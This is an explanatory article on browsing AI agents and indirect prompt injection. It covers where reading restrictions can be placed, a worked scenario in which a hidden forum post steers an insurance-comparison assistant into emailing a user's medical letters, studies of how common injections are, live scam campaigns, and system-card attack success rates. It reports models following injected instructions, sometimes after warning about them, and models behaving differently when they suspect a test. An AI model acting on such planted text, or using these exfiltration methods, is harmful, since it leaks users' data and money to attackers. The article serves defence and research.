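# Should AI agents with live web access be restricted in what they read?

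## What does a browsing agent read, and where can its reading be restricted?

A browsing agent is an AI model that searches the web, opens pages and acts on them to carry out a task for a user. Google builds one into its Chrome browser, OpenAI offers one in ChatGPT and in its own browser, Atlas, and Anthropic gives developers a tool that lets its Claude models fetch live pages. A chatbot without web access works from its training and what the user types. During a task, a browsing agent also reads text by people whom neither the user nor the developer knows, and some of that text can redirect the agent, misinform it or change how it behaves. A reading restriction is any rule or filter that keeps some web content away from the agent, and developers and security specialists disagree about how far such restrictions should go.

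### The loop

A browsing agent is a language model inside a fairly simple program. The program sends the model the user's task and a description of the tools it may call, such as a web search, a fetch tool that returns the text of a page, or a browser in which it can click and type. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the record of the session, and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a quick question takes two or three turns, while a complex task can take dozens of tool calls.

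Apart from its training, the model has only that record to work from. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that the company's Copilot agent calls the model exactly once on each pass through the loop, and that each call includes the full history: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and every earlier tool call and result. All the text and images the model receives on a call are known as its context. A page that the agent opened at step two is normally still in the context at step twenty, when the agent is doing something quite different. The program replaces the older part of the context with a summary only when space runs short. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so on a long task the user's own wording can be lost while the latest web page stays in full.

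A page can reach the model as plain text, as the HTML markup behind the page, as an accessibility tree (the structured outline that browsers produce for screen readers) or as a screenshot. The markup includes content that ordinary visitors don't see, such as comments in the code. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared three formats, alone and in combination, on copies of six well-known sites, including Amazon and Gmail, and found very small differences in how often attacks on agents worked.

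Browsing agents read large amounts of text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for Claude's page fetcher, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and a research paper at about 125,000.

### An example: three insurance plans

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their email account to compare three health insurance plans online and recommend one. The account contains information relevant to the choice, such as the current policy, letters from a clinic, and perhaps a child's diagnosis. The assistant searches for the plans and opens each insurer's page, then a comparison site, and then a forum where customers complain about refused claims.

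A dozen average pages contain some 30,000 tokens, compared with perhaps thirty in the user's request. When the model picks its next step, nearly all the web text in its context comes from insurers' marketing departments, a comparison site that may earn a commission, and anonymous posters. The same context may also include the clinic letters.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore orders from strangers

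Language models have no built-in way to apply the obvious remedy, which is to treat the user's request as an instruction and everything else as information. Other software does this routinely. A database, for example, can accept a visitor's input in a slot whose contents it will never execute. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that orders the system to approve it, and the model may comply because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's are both just text.

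This is called prompt injection, where text in outside content causes the model to follow instructions its user never gave. In the insurance task, a forum post could include an instruction for any AI assistant to look up the user's medical letters and paste them into its next message.

Developers do add markers to outside text. Google (2026), in guidance for people who build browser agents, recommends "spotlighting", in which the program wraps outside text in special tags or encodes it, and the developer instructs the model to treat it as data. Google considers tags appropriate only for low risks, because an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the page and make the text after it appear to be outside the wrapping. Encoding prevents this but uses about a third more tokens. Either marker works only as far as the model follows the instruction to respect it, and the model receives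 that instruction in the same stream of text as the page. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close this vulnerability as completely as programmers closed the equivalent one in databases.

### Where a limit can go

If the model cannot reliably sort what it reads, someone can still decide what reaches it at several points in the insurance task.

The crudest restriction is a fixed list of sites. An allowlist names the only sites an agent may open, and a blocklist names sites it may not open. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts either. A cautious developer might allow only the three insurers and one public comparison service, which would shut out the forum. But a fixed list has to be written before anyone knows what the task will need, a problem Google's design for Chrome tries to avoid. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate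 gating component that selects the sites relevant to each task without access to web content. It sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. The agent could then read the comparison site but not type into it, while it could fill in an insurer's quote form. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act, so in December 2025 the limit on reading was not yet fully in place.

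A finer limit applies to exact addresses. It guards against exfiltration, the sending of a user's private data to someone who should not have it. Opening a page sends its address to the site's server, and an address can contain data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes the standard attack. The attacker injects an instruction for the model to collect private data, encode it in a web address on the attacker's site, and fetch that address. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. To prevent this, Chrome restricts addresses that the model composes to known public ones, and Claude's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in search results. Willison considers this last rule the most protective of the fetch tool's built-in address policies, but considers an allowlist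 much stronger. The rule does very little to limit reading, however, because the agent can still open any page that a search turns up, including the forum.

An agent's reading can also be restricted to parts of a page. Chrome's design leaves out frames from sites unrelated to the task, which removes most advertising. It would not remove the forum post, because the post is part of the page the agent came to read. Length caps are cruder. Anthropic lets developers cut a page off at a set number of tokens, and Google advises them to reject overly long tool results entirely, reasoning that more untrusted text gives an attacker more room. Claude can also write a short program that extracts the useful part of a page, such as a table of premiums, before anything enters the context. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way to save tokens, but it also keeps out text written by strangers.

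Developers can also scan the page with a classifier, a model used only to flag likely injections. Under Google's guidance, the program returns an error in place of flagged content, so the agent never sees it. In Chrome, according to Parker, the classifier runs in parallel with the main model and blocks actions that stem from a flagged page, which the agent has already read by then.

Another approach leaves the page unchanged but changes which model reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetches web pages in a separate context window to keep malicious prompts out of the main one. In the insurance task, one model with no access to the email account would read the forum and the brochures and write a summary. A second model, with access to the clinic letters, would work only from that summary. This greatly limits what can reach the second model from the web, but a false premium can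 still get through in the summary, and so can an instruction if the first model copies it. Chrome applies the idea more strictly to a model that checks the agent's proposed actions. This model receives a description of each action but no unfiltered page content.

The last place to set a limit is after the reading, when the agent acts. Chrome is meant to ask for the user's permission before the agent completes a purchase or sends a message. In the insurance task, the assistant could read the whole forum post, and even be misled by it, but it would still need a click from the user before emailing the letters. Limiting actions in this way is the main alternative to restricting what the agent reads.

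Users can also limit the data an agent can access, without restricting the web or the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for the public, recommends giving an agent only the data it needs and browsing logged out when the task allows it. If the user disconnects the email account, the forum post can't be used to steal emails, though it can still spoil the comparison.

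### How reading goes wrong

Data theft is only one possible harm. In *AI Agent Traps*, published in March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind sort web content built to exploit agents into six classes according to what it targets. The insurance cases in the table are illustrations.

| Class of trap | Target | A case in the insurance task |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | An insurer's page contains invisible text that orders AI visitors to recommend its plan |
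| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A page praises one plan over and over in the tone of an official guide |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | A false note about the user's preferences enters the assistant's stored memory |
| Behavioural control | Action | A forum post orders the assistant to send the clinic letters to an outside address |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fake report of an insurer's collapse sets thousands of assistants cancelling policies |
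| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | The assistant presents a harmful form as routine, and a tired user approves it |

The classes overlap, and the researchers call the last two more theoretical than the rest. When deciding what to keep away from an agent, it is easier to group the harms by whether the text gives the agent instructions, misleads it, corrupts its memory or shifts its values.

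Orders include both content injection, which mostly concerns how an order is hidden, and behavioural control, which concerns what it tells the agent to do. Misleading text is harder to screen because it need not contain any order. Franklin and colleagues note that traps are often indistinguishable from harmless persuasive language. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) measures the damage by planting one, three or five malicious passages among ten that the agent retrieves. The passages are written like a professor's article, a news-wire report or a rumour. The "drift rate" is the share of wrong verdicts among the cases in which the agent gives a verdict, so an assistant drifts if it repeats a planted figure for a plan's deductible, but not if it reports that it cannot establish the deductible.

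Poisoned memory can outlast the page it came from. Many assistants keep notes between sessions, so a false entry from this year's comparison could resurface at next year's renewal. Franklin and colleagues cite an attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases that succeeded more than 80% of the time and left ordinary behaviour largely unaffected, which would make it hard for a user to notice.

The scheme has no separate class for shifts in values, known as in-context value drift. This is a change in the preferences a model states or acts on, caused by text in its context while its weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. The nearest entries are planted examples from which a model picks up a pattern, and "persona hyperstition", in which a model finds public talk about its character through search and begins to match the description. Franklin and colleagues also report an experiment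 in which AI shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading anxiety-inducing stories. A forum about refused cancer claims is full of such stories, written by people who aren't trying to manipulate anyone's assistant. The DeepMind scheme covers only content engineered to exploit agents, so it excludes both that forum and an honest page with last year's premiums. A reading restriction aimed only at attackers would miss them too.

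### The main positions

Most products combine several of these limits, and the disagreement is largely about which of them should carry the weight.

- **Open reading, limited actions.** OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the case that spotting a well-made attack is as hard as spotting a lie, so developers should limit what a misled agent can do.
- **Filtered reading.** The agent may roam, but a scanner removes suspect content before the model sees it, as Google advises alongside checks on actions.
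- **Listed sites only.** The agent opens nothing outside an approved list, which costs it much of the web and, if the list is tight enough, gives the strong protection against exfiltration that Willison describes.
- **No browsing agents for now.** David C takes this view case by case: where a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, a language model may be the wrong tool, and the user with the clinic letters would compare the three plans by hand.

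## How does a web page take over an agent, and how common are such pages?

In the insurance task, the attacker registers on the complaints forum and writes a believable post about a refused claim, naming a large insurer so that the post will appear in searches. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a paragraph for AI assistants, formatted so that human visitors see blank space. The paragraph presents searching the user's medical correspondence as a normal part of comparing plans and gives an address for sending the results.

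The assistant searches for complaints about the insurer and opens the thread, which adds the hidden paragraph to the context along with the rest of the page. The context now contains both the user's request for a comparison and a stranger's instructions for how to do one. If the model follows those instructions, it requests a search of the mailbox. The program can't distinguish this from a search the user would want, since the user connected the mailbox, so it returns the clinic letters. The context now contains both the letters and the attacker's address. The model requests an email sending the letters to that address, and the program sends it. The model then finishes the comparison and recommends a plan, and nothing seems wrong unless the user happens to look in the sent folder.

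The theft succeeds only if the agent opens the thread, the hidden text survives the conversion, the model complies at least twice, and the program allows both the search and the email.

Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues described this kind of attack in their 2023 paper *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They called it indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where an application will retrieve it, instead of talking to the model directly.

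### How text that nobody sees reaches the model

A web page's styling can hide text from people by making it white on white, shrinking it to one pixel or placing it far off the edge of the screen. Programs that prepare pages for a model often keep the words and ignore the styling, so the model can read text that people can't see. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this on a home-built system of agents with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI readers, five of them hidden. The text extractor dropped two, a comment in the code and an image description, because neither counts as page text. The other four reached the model as ordinary sentences, just like the collection days. The model reported all four as untrusted and obeyed none of them.

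Where an attacker can hide an instruction depends on the format the agent receives. Full markup includes the comments that Saxton's extractor dropped. On GitHub, the site where programmers share code, most agents read the raw text of a bug report, including comments that people don't see in the formatted version. Attackers who don't know which format an agent receives can target several at once. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advert with 24 injection attempts on one page. Some used invisible text, some split a command across several page elements, and some relied on a script that decoded the instruction only after the page loaded.

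Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub. After they removed routine software markers, 4.9 million still contained hidden text, mostly notes to human editors, disused text and other markers left by tools. Only 2,281 contained hidden text aimed at an AI, and most of that came from projects coordinating their own agents.

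### A search of 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a site). Running a detection model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, along with common rewordings.

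The search returned 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or quoted one. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

Very few of the injections came from people like the attacker on the forum. Site operators had put 80.6% of them on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that outside contributors had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts, and only 1.8%, or 220 injections, were in comments and other user posts. The 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts, since an operator can put an injection on hundreds of pages by adding one line to a site's template. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection then.

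To study what the injections were for, the researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers, for a total of 15,387. Some injections have several aims, so the counts below overlap.

| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output | 8,894 | Return a long run of random numbers |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Don't train on this text or reuse this biography |
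| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply if you are an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the task and do something unrelated |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | Reveal the developer's standing instructions |

A good part of this is self-defence by site owners. They have long used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary and AI agents don't consistently respect it, so some owners put instructions to agents in the page itself. In its own scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, Google found a site that tried to lure AI readers to a second page that streams text endlessly. The owner's motive makes little difference to the person whose agent gets stuck there. A health insurer that wants to keep scrapers off its price tables could spoil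 an honest customer's comparison as thoroughly as a vandal could.

The theft in the insurance example barely appears in this data. Of the 15,387 injections, four asked for secrets.

### Whether models obey what is out there

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on 100 of the distinct injections. They asked every model to summarise a page containing each injection, supplied in four formats, and read all 5,200 results by hand. Plain text with the markup stripped out was the riskiest format. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of those runs, and the small open models did so in 8%. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate across all models was 1.1% for HTML markup, 1.1% for a structured browser snapshot and 0.2% for the server's raw response. According to the researchers, markup contains signs that a passage was hidden, and without those signs the injected instruction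 looks like any other sentence.

Some of the gap comes from failed runs. About 20% of runs with markup and 26% of runs with raw responses ended in an error because the page was too long for the model. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate for markup from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text.

In six runs, the model warned about the malicious injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

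None of the models in this test could open a mailbox or send anything, so the results cover only whether a page can change a summary. An agent with tools might do better or worse. The researchers also used the injections as they found them, and most were crude. An attacker who revises the text against a particular model is much more likely to succeed.

### Eight pages in a million

9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion is about 8 per million, or one in 124,000. (Nakibly and Babo put the figure for the open web at 13 per million, but they count injections instead of pages and include the ones from Censys and Shodan.) If the insurance assistant opened a dozen pages at random, its chance of meeting an injection would be about 1 in 10,000. One user could reasonably ignore that, but a company whose agent did a million such comparisons a day would encounter injections in about a hundred of them.

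Even this figure is too high for agents whose fetch tool returns only a page's text. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 Common Crawl injections are in HTTP headers, the metadata a server sends before a page, and such a tool never passes those headers to the model.

But 8 per million probably understates the danger from attackers, partly because of the search method. Searching for a list of English phrases misses injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login, and a hostile site can show its injection only to AI visitors and serve the archive a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

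Other evidence suggests that results depend heavily on the phrase list. Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list, with 3,721 phrases, on a month of GitHub activity. After they discarded text by project owners and AI review tools, 116 of the remaining 123 candidates were false alarms, mostly coincidental English and people discussing or testing prompt injection. They then abandoned keywords and looked for concealed text. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pages with injections, most of which had appeared on live sites, and classed only 4,180 as the "ignore previous instructions" type. A good phrase list would also catch some of the others, such as orders to take on a new role, but would surely miss many.

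The larger problem with the average is that agents don't open pages at random. They follow search results and links, and attackers can influence both. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, studied pages that one browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic checks had marked about 1.1 million of them as possible injections. From these, three language models, each voting twice, picked out 58,036 that contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. That is six times the number Khodayari and colleagues found in 1.2 billion archived pages, but the two studies can't be compared as rates, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many pages the agent read in total and used a different detection method.

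Nakibly and Babo found only 43 attacks among the 142.7 million GitHub items, or one in 3.3 million, which makes malicious injections there much rarer than injections of all kinds on the open web. But the attackers chose their targets. Twenty-four attacks addressed a specific agent that the project was known to run, and 19 were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's configuration first. Agents on GitHub often hold access keys, and 19 of the 43 attacks tried to steal such keys or other secrets, compared with four in 15,387 on the open web. An average over all of GitHub is therefore of little use to the people who maintain the targeted projects.

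Rates also vary with a site's popularity. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most visited domains and a sharp rise beyond the top 100,000, although job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top. In the insurance task, the big insurers' own sites are probably the safest to read, and an obscure comparison site or forum the riskiest.

### Criminals and demonstrations

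In many well-known cases of prompt injection, researchers attacked a product to show that it could be done. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July, one of them by attacking Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Other researchers have extracted credentials from coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub using only the titles of proposed code changes and comments on bug reports. These demonstrations prove that real products have weaknesses, but they aren't evidence that anyone is using those weaknesses against the public.

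Criminals have begun trying to take over agents this way, though. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, documents two live campaigns. One is a fake documentation site for a Python library, filled with search terms to attract coding agents looking for help with the library. The site presents a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error and gives a payment link, both in text positioned off the screen and in the data that search engines read. It also offers payment in cryptocurrency, after which a script produces a fake licence key. Zscaler traced ten code repositories by the same actor, each leading to a similar site.

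To test the trick, the company built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It is unknown whether any real user's agent has paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site charges, and the site shows the same payment options to human visitors. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low prices may be deliberate, since a charge of a few dollars is unlikely to set off fraud alerts and fits within a typical agent's spending limit.

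The other campaign imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that tells models to rank the fake site first. Whether the attack worked depended on what else the model had read. When Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. A restriction that happened to block the real site would have made this attack easier.

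Unit 42 lists a dozen more live cases. The scam advert with 24 injections targeted AI systems that approve adverts, though Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad checker. Other pages push agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation or buy running shoes. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list, so the two companies' findings overlap. Both companies sell protection against the attacks they describe.

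The most carefully targeted live attack in these reports was on GitHub. In July 2026 someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A hidden comment in it contained instructions, disguised as a maintenance procedure, for the AI that checks new reports for duplicates. The AI was supposed to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step could leak it. Nakibly and Babo don't report that the attack succeeded. When they replayed all 43 GitHub attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

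Attempts seem to be increasing from a low base. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025, though it judged most to be the work of individuals running pranks or experiments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing dedicated tools by August. Neither the security companies nor the GitHub study identifies a user who lost money or data to a page that had hijacked their agent, but a successful theft might well go unreported. The user in the insurance task, for example, still got a recommendation and had no reason to check the sent folder.

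## How well do current agents resist injected instructions?

The theft in the insurance task works only if the model follows the hidden paragraph's instructions, and models differ greatly in how often they do. Developers publish test results on this in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Results improved a great deal during 2026, but they are easy to misread because they can depend heavily on the attacker. In one set of coding tests, one attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in fewer than 3% of attempts and another in more than 90%.

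### What the rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants. To measure it, testers build scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a page or file containing an injection, and usually a program that checks whether the harmful action happened. In the insurance case, the program would check whether an email containing the clinic letters had left the account. The attacker normally gets many attempts at each scenario, so testers can report either the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one did.

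Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a browser test of 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, which estimates how often a single attack works. At least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios (8.5%), which estimates the share of situations a persistent attacker could exploit.

The rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts. An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and revises the attack, while a static test replays a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic warns that static lists can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist every familiar pattern and still fail against a new one.

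Finally, a result may apply to the model alone or to the product built around it. Anthropic's products use "probes" to scan incoming text for injections, and some also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. With auto mode on, an attack has to get past the probes, get the model to follow it, and then get past the classifier.

### Why 200 attempts are not 200 rolls of a die

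The success rate for many injection attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one attempt alone. VentureBeat reports results from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the figure after 200 attempts would be almost 100%.

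If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance that all 200 would fail is 0.822 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 100 quadrillion. The attacker's chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt and 99% by the 24th.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's later cards use 14 scenarios for this kind of test, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If this test also used 14, all 200 attempts failed in three of them. First attempts in the other eleven must then have succeeded about 23% of the time to produce the overall average of 17.8%.

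In the Opus 5 browser results, successful attacks were also concentrated in a few scenarios. With ten attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and within those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded. If the overall success rate of 3.70% had applied equally and independently to every attempt, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

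An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular job. A company whose agent compares insurance plans repeats nearly the same scenario thousands of times. If that scenario is hard to attack, nearly every injection will fail, however many the agent encounters, but if it is easy, an attacker with the right page may succeed against a large share of the agents that visit it, even though the system card reports a low average.

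Resistance also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which often failed with a graphical interface, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

That coding result would probably not be repeated in today's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results from two versions of Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Both versions attacked the same 40 coding scenarios 200 times each. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on a wider range of attacks.

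| Attacker | Opus 5 without probes | Opus 5 with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 of 40 scenarios |
| Newer Shade | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |

This comparison is fair because only the attacker changed. The probes still stopped most of the newer attacker's attempts, but at least one got through in every scenario.

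Anthropic calls this a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent. Making 200 attempts on one target also increases the chance of detection. This argument is reasonable for a company's private coding agent but weaker for a consumer product, because anyone can install the same browser extension, connect a dummy email account and test malicious pages in private until one works. Some of the attackers on GitHub had also studied their targets in advance.

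### Browser results in 2026

The browser tests are the closest match for the insurance assistant. Anthropic's July and September cards use different sets of scenarios, so figures from one can't be compared with figures from the other. Every result in the table comes from a model with extended thinking on, meaning it reasons in writing before it acts.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
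|---|---|---|---|
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| July, 129 scenarios | Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 scenarios | 0 |
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 scenarios | 0 |
| July, 129 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 scenarios | 0 |
| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5 | 6.04%, 18 scenarios | 0.09%, 1 scenario |
| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0 |
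| September, 110 scenarios | Opus 5 | 2.09%, 7 scenarios | 0 |
| September, 110 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.28%, 2 scenarios | 0 |

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large and was measured on a single test. But resistance doesn't simply rise with general ability. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, followed the injected instructions in more than half of the July scenarios, while Sonnet 5, from its mid-range line, did best in both tests.

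*Section 8*, an online summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attackers broke Opus 4.6 in 80.41% of 148 browser environments and Mythos Preview in only one. A change in the attacks could explain the rise from that one breach to the 71 for Mythos 5 in July just as well as a decline in the resistance of Anthropic's models could, so joining these results into one series would be misleading.

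The same model can score differently on the same scenarios in different tests. Against the older Shade attacker, Opus 5 had a coding rate of 0.56% in the July card and 2.68% in the September one. The main reason appears to be that the September test included a product feature called fallback. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model that is less useful to criminals but easier to hijack. Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 in that test. Sonnet 5 has no fallback, and its rate stayed at 0.3%.

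Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 also came after a fallback to another model. In the browser test, Anthropic counted 29 successes, 20 of them against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in 11% of attempts. About one in six attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with under 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole attempt. This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, because the attempts that set off a hacking classifier may well be the more dangerous ones. Still, a user who picks the newest model for its resistance to injection may be relying on an older one when an attack arrives.

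Anthropic published another *System Card* (2026) on 22 September, the day it released Opus 5.5. In it, Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

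### What zero in 129 can establish

The Opus 5 result with auto mode drew attention because it was zero. The technology site The Decoder, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, called the model nearly immune within Anthropic's own software, but noted that the zero applies only with auto mode on.

A test with no failures doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If an attack has probability p of succeeding in each scenario, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios is (1 − p)^129. That chance is about 27% if p is 1%, and about 5% if p is 2.3%.

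By the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is about 2.3% for Opus 5, which had no broken scenarios out of 129, and about 2.7% for Fable 5.1, which had none out of 110. Opus 4.8, with one broken scenario out of 129, could have a true rate of up to about 3.6%, so the zero for Opus 5 is only slight evidence that it is safer than Opus 4.8 once auto mode is on.

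The results without safeguards show that the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent. If the first attempt fails, the next nine are likely to fail too. Counting all 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 separately would therefore make the limit too low, at about 0.23%. The July and September tests can't simply be added together either, because Anthropic doesn't present them as fresh samples from one population.

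The 2.3% limit also assumes that the scenarios represent what agents will encounter. They are harsher than real life in two ways. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the attack, whereas in practice the insurance assistant might never open the attacker's thread. Professional attackers wrote the injections, and most injections on the open web are much cruder.

In other respects the tests may be too easy. For the September version, the attackers developed their injections against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models. The injections still worked on the bare models, but an attacker who had spent weeks studying auto mode itself might have found better ones. The newer Shade attacker got past the coding probes in all 40 scenarios for Opus 5. That test didn't include auto mode's check on actions, so it doesn't show that auto mode would fail in a browser, but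 it does show that reassuring results can change quickly.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of its models' behaviour. In 32% of the transcripts for Opus 5, and 43% for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The audits did not test resistance to injection, and cheema complains that nobody outside the company can tell which way the awareness pushed the results. If a model became more suspicious of web pages during an injection test, the test would overstate its resistance.

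OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### How other developers' models compare

The best comparison between companies comes from Gray Swan, which built an indirect prompt injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack models, then takes the attacks that work on several models and tries them on others. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and the attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

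In the July version, which had 28 scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with a probability of 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, was 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. (Fifteen independent attempts at 3.1% would have given about 38%, so successes cluster in weak scenarios here too.)

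Gray Swan then expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios. The rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts more than doubled, to 4.8%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reports these figures in its own card, but Gray Swan ran the tests and left Claude's injection-specific safeguards off.

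OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August. Attacks that a user typed directly worked on Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in web pages, emails, files and other tool results, the kind that matters for browsing agents, worked 3.77% of the time.

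OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. In Gray Swan's July test, Sol was the most resistant, with a success rate of 20.0% after 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures describe an older generation.

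### Persuasion and attacks on real products

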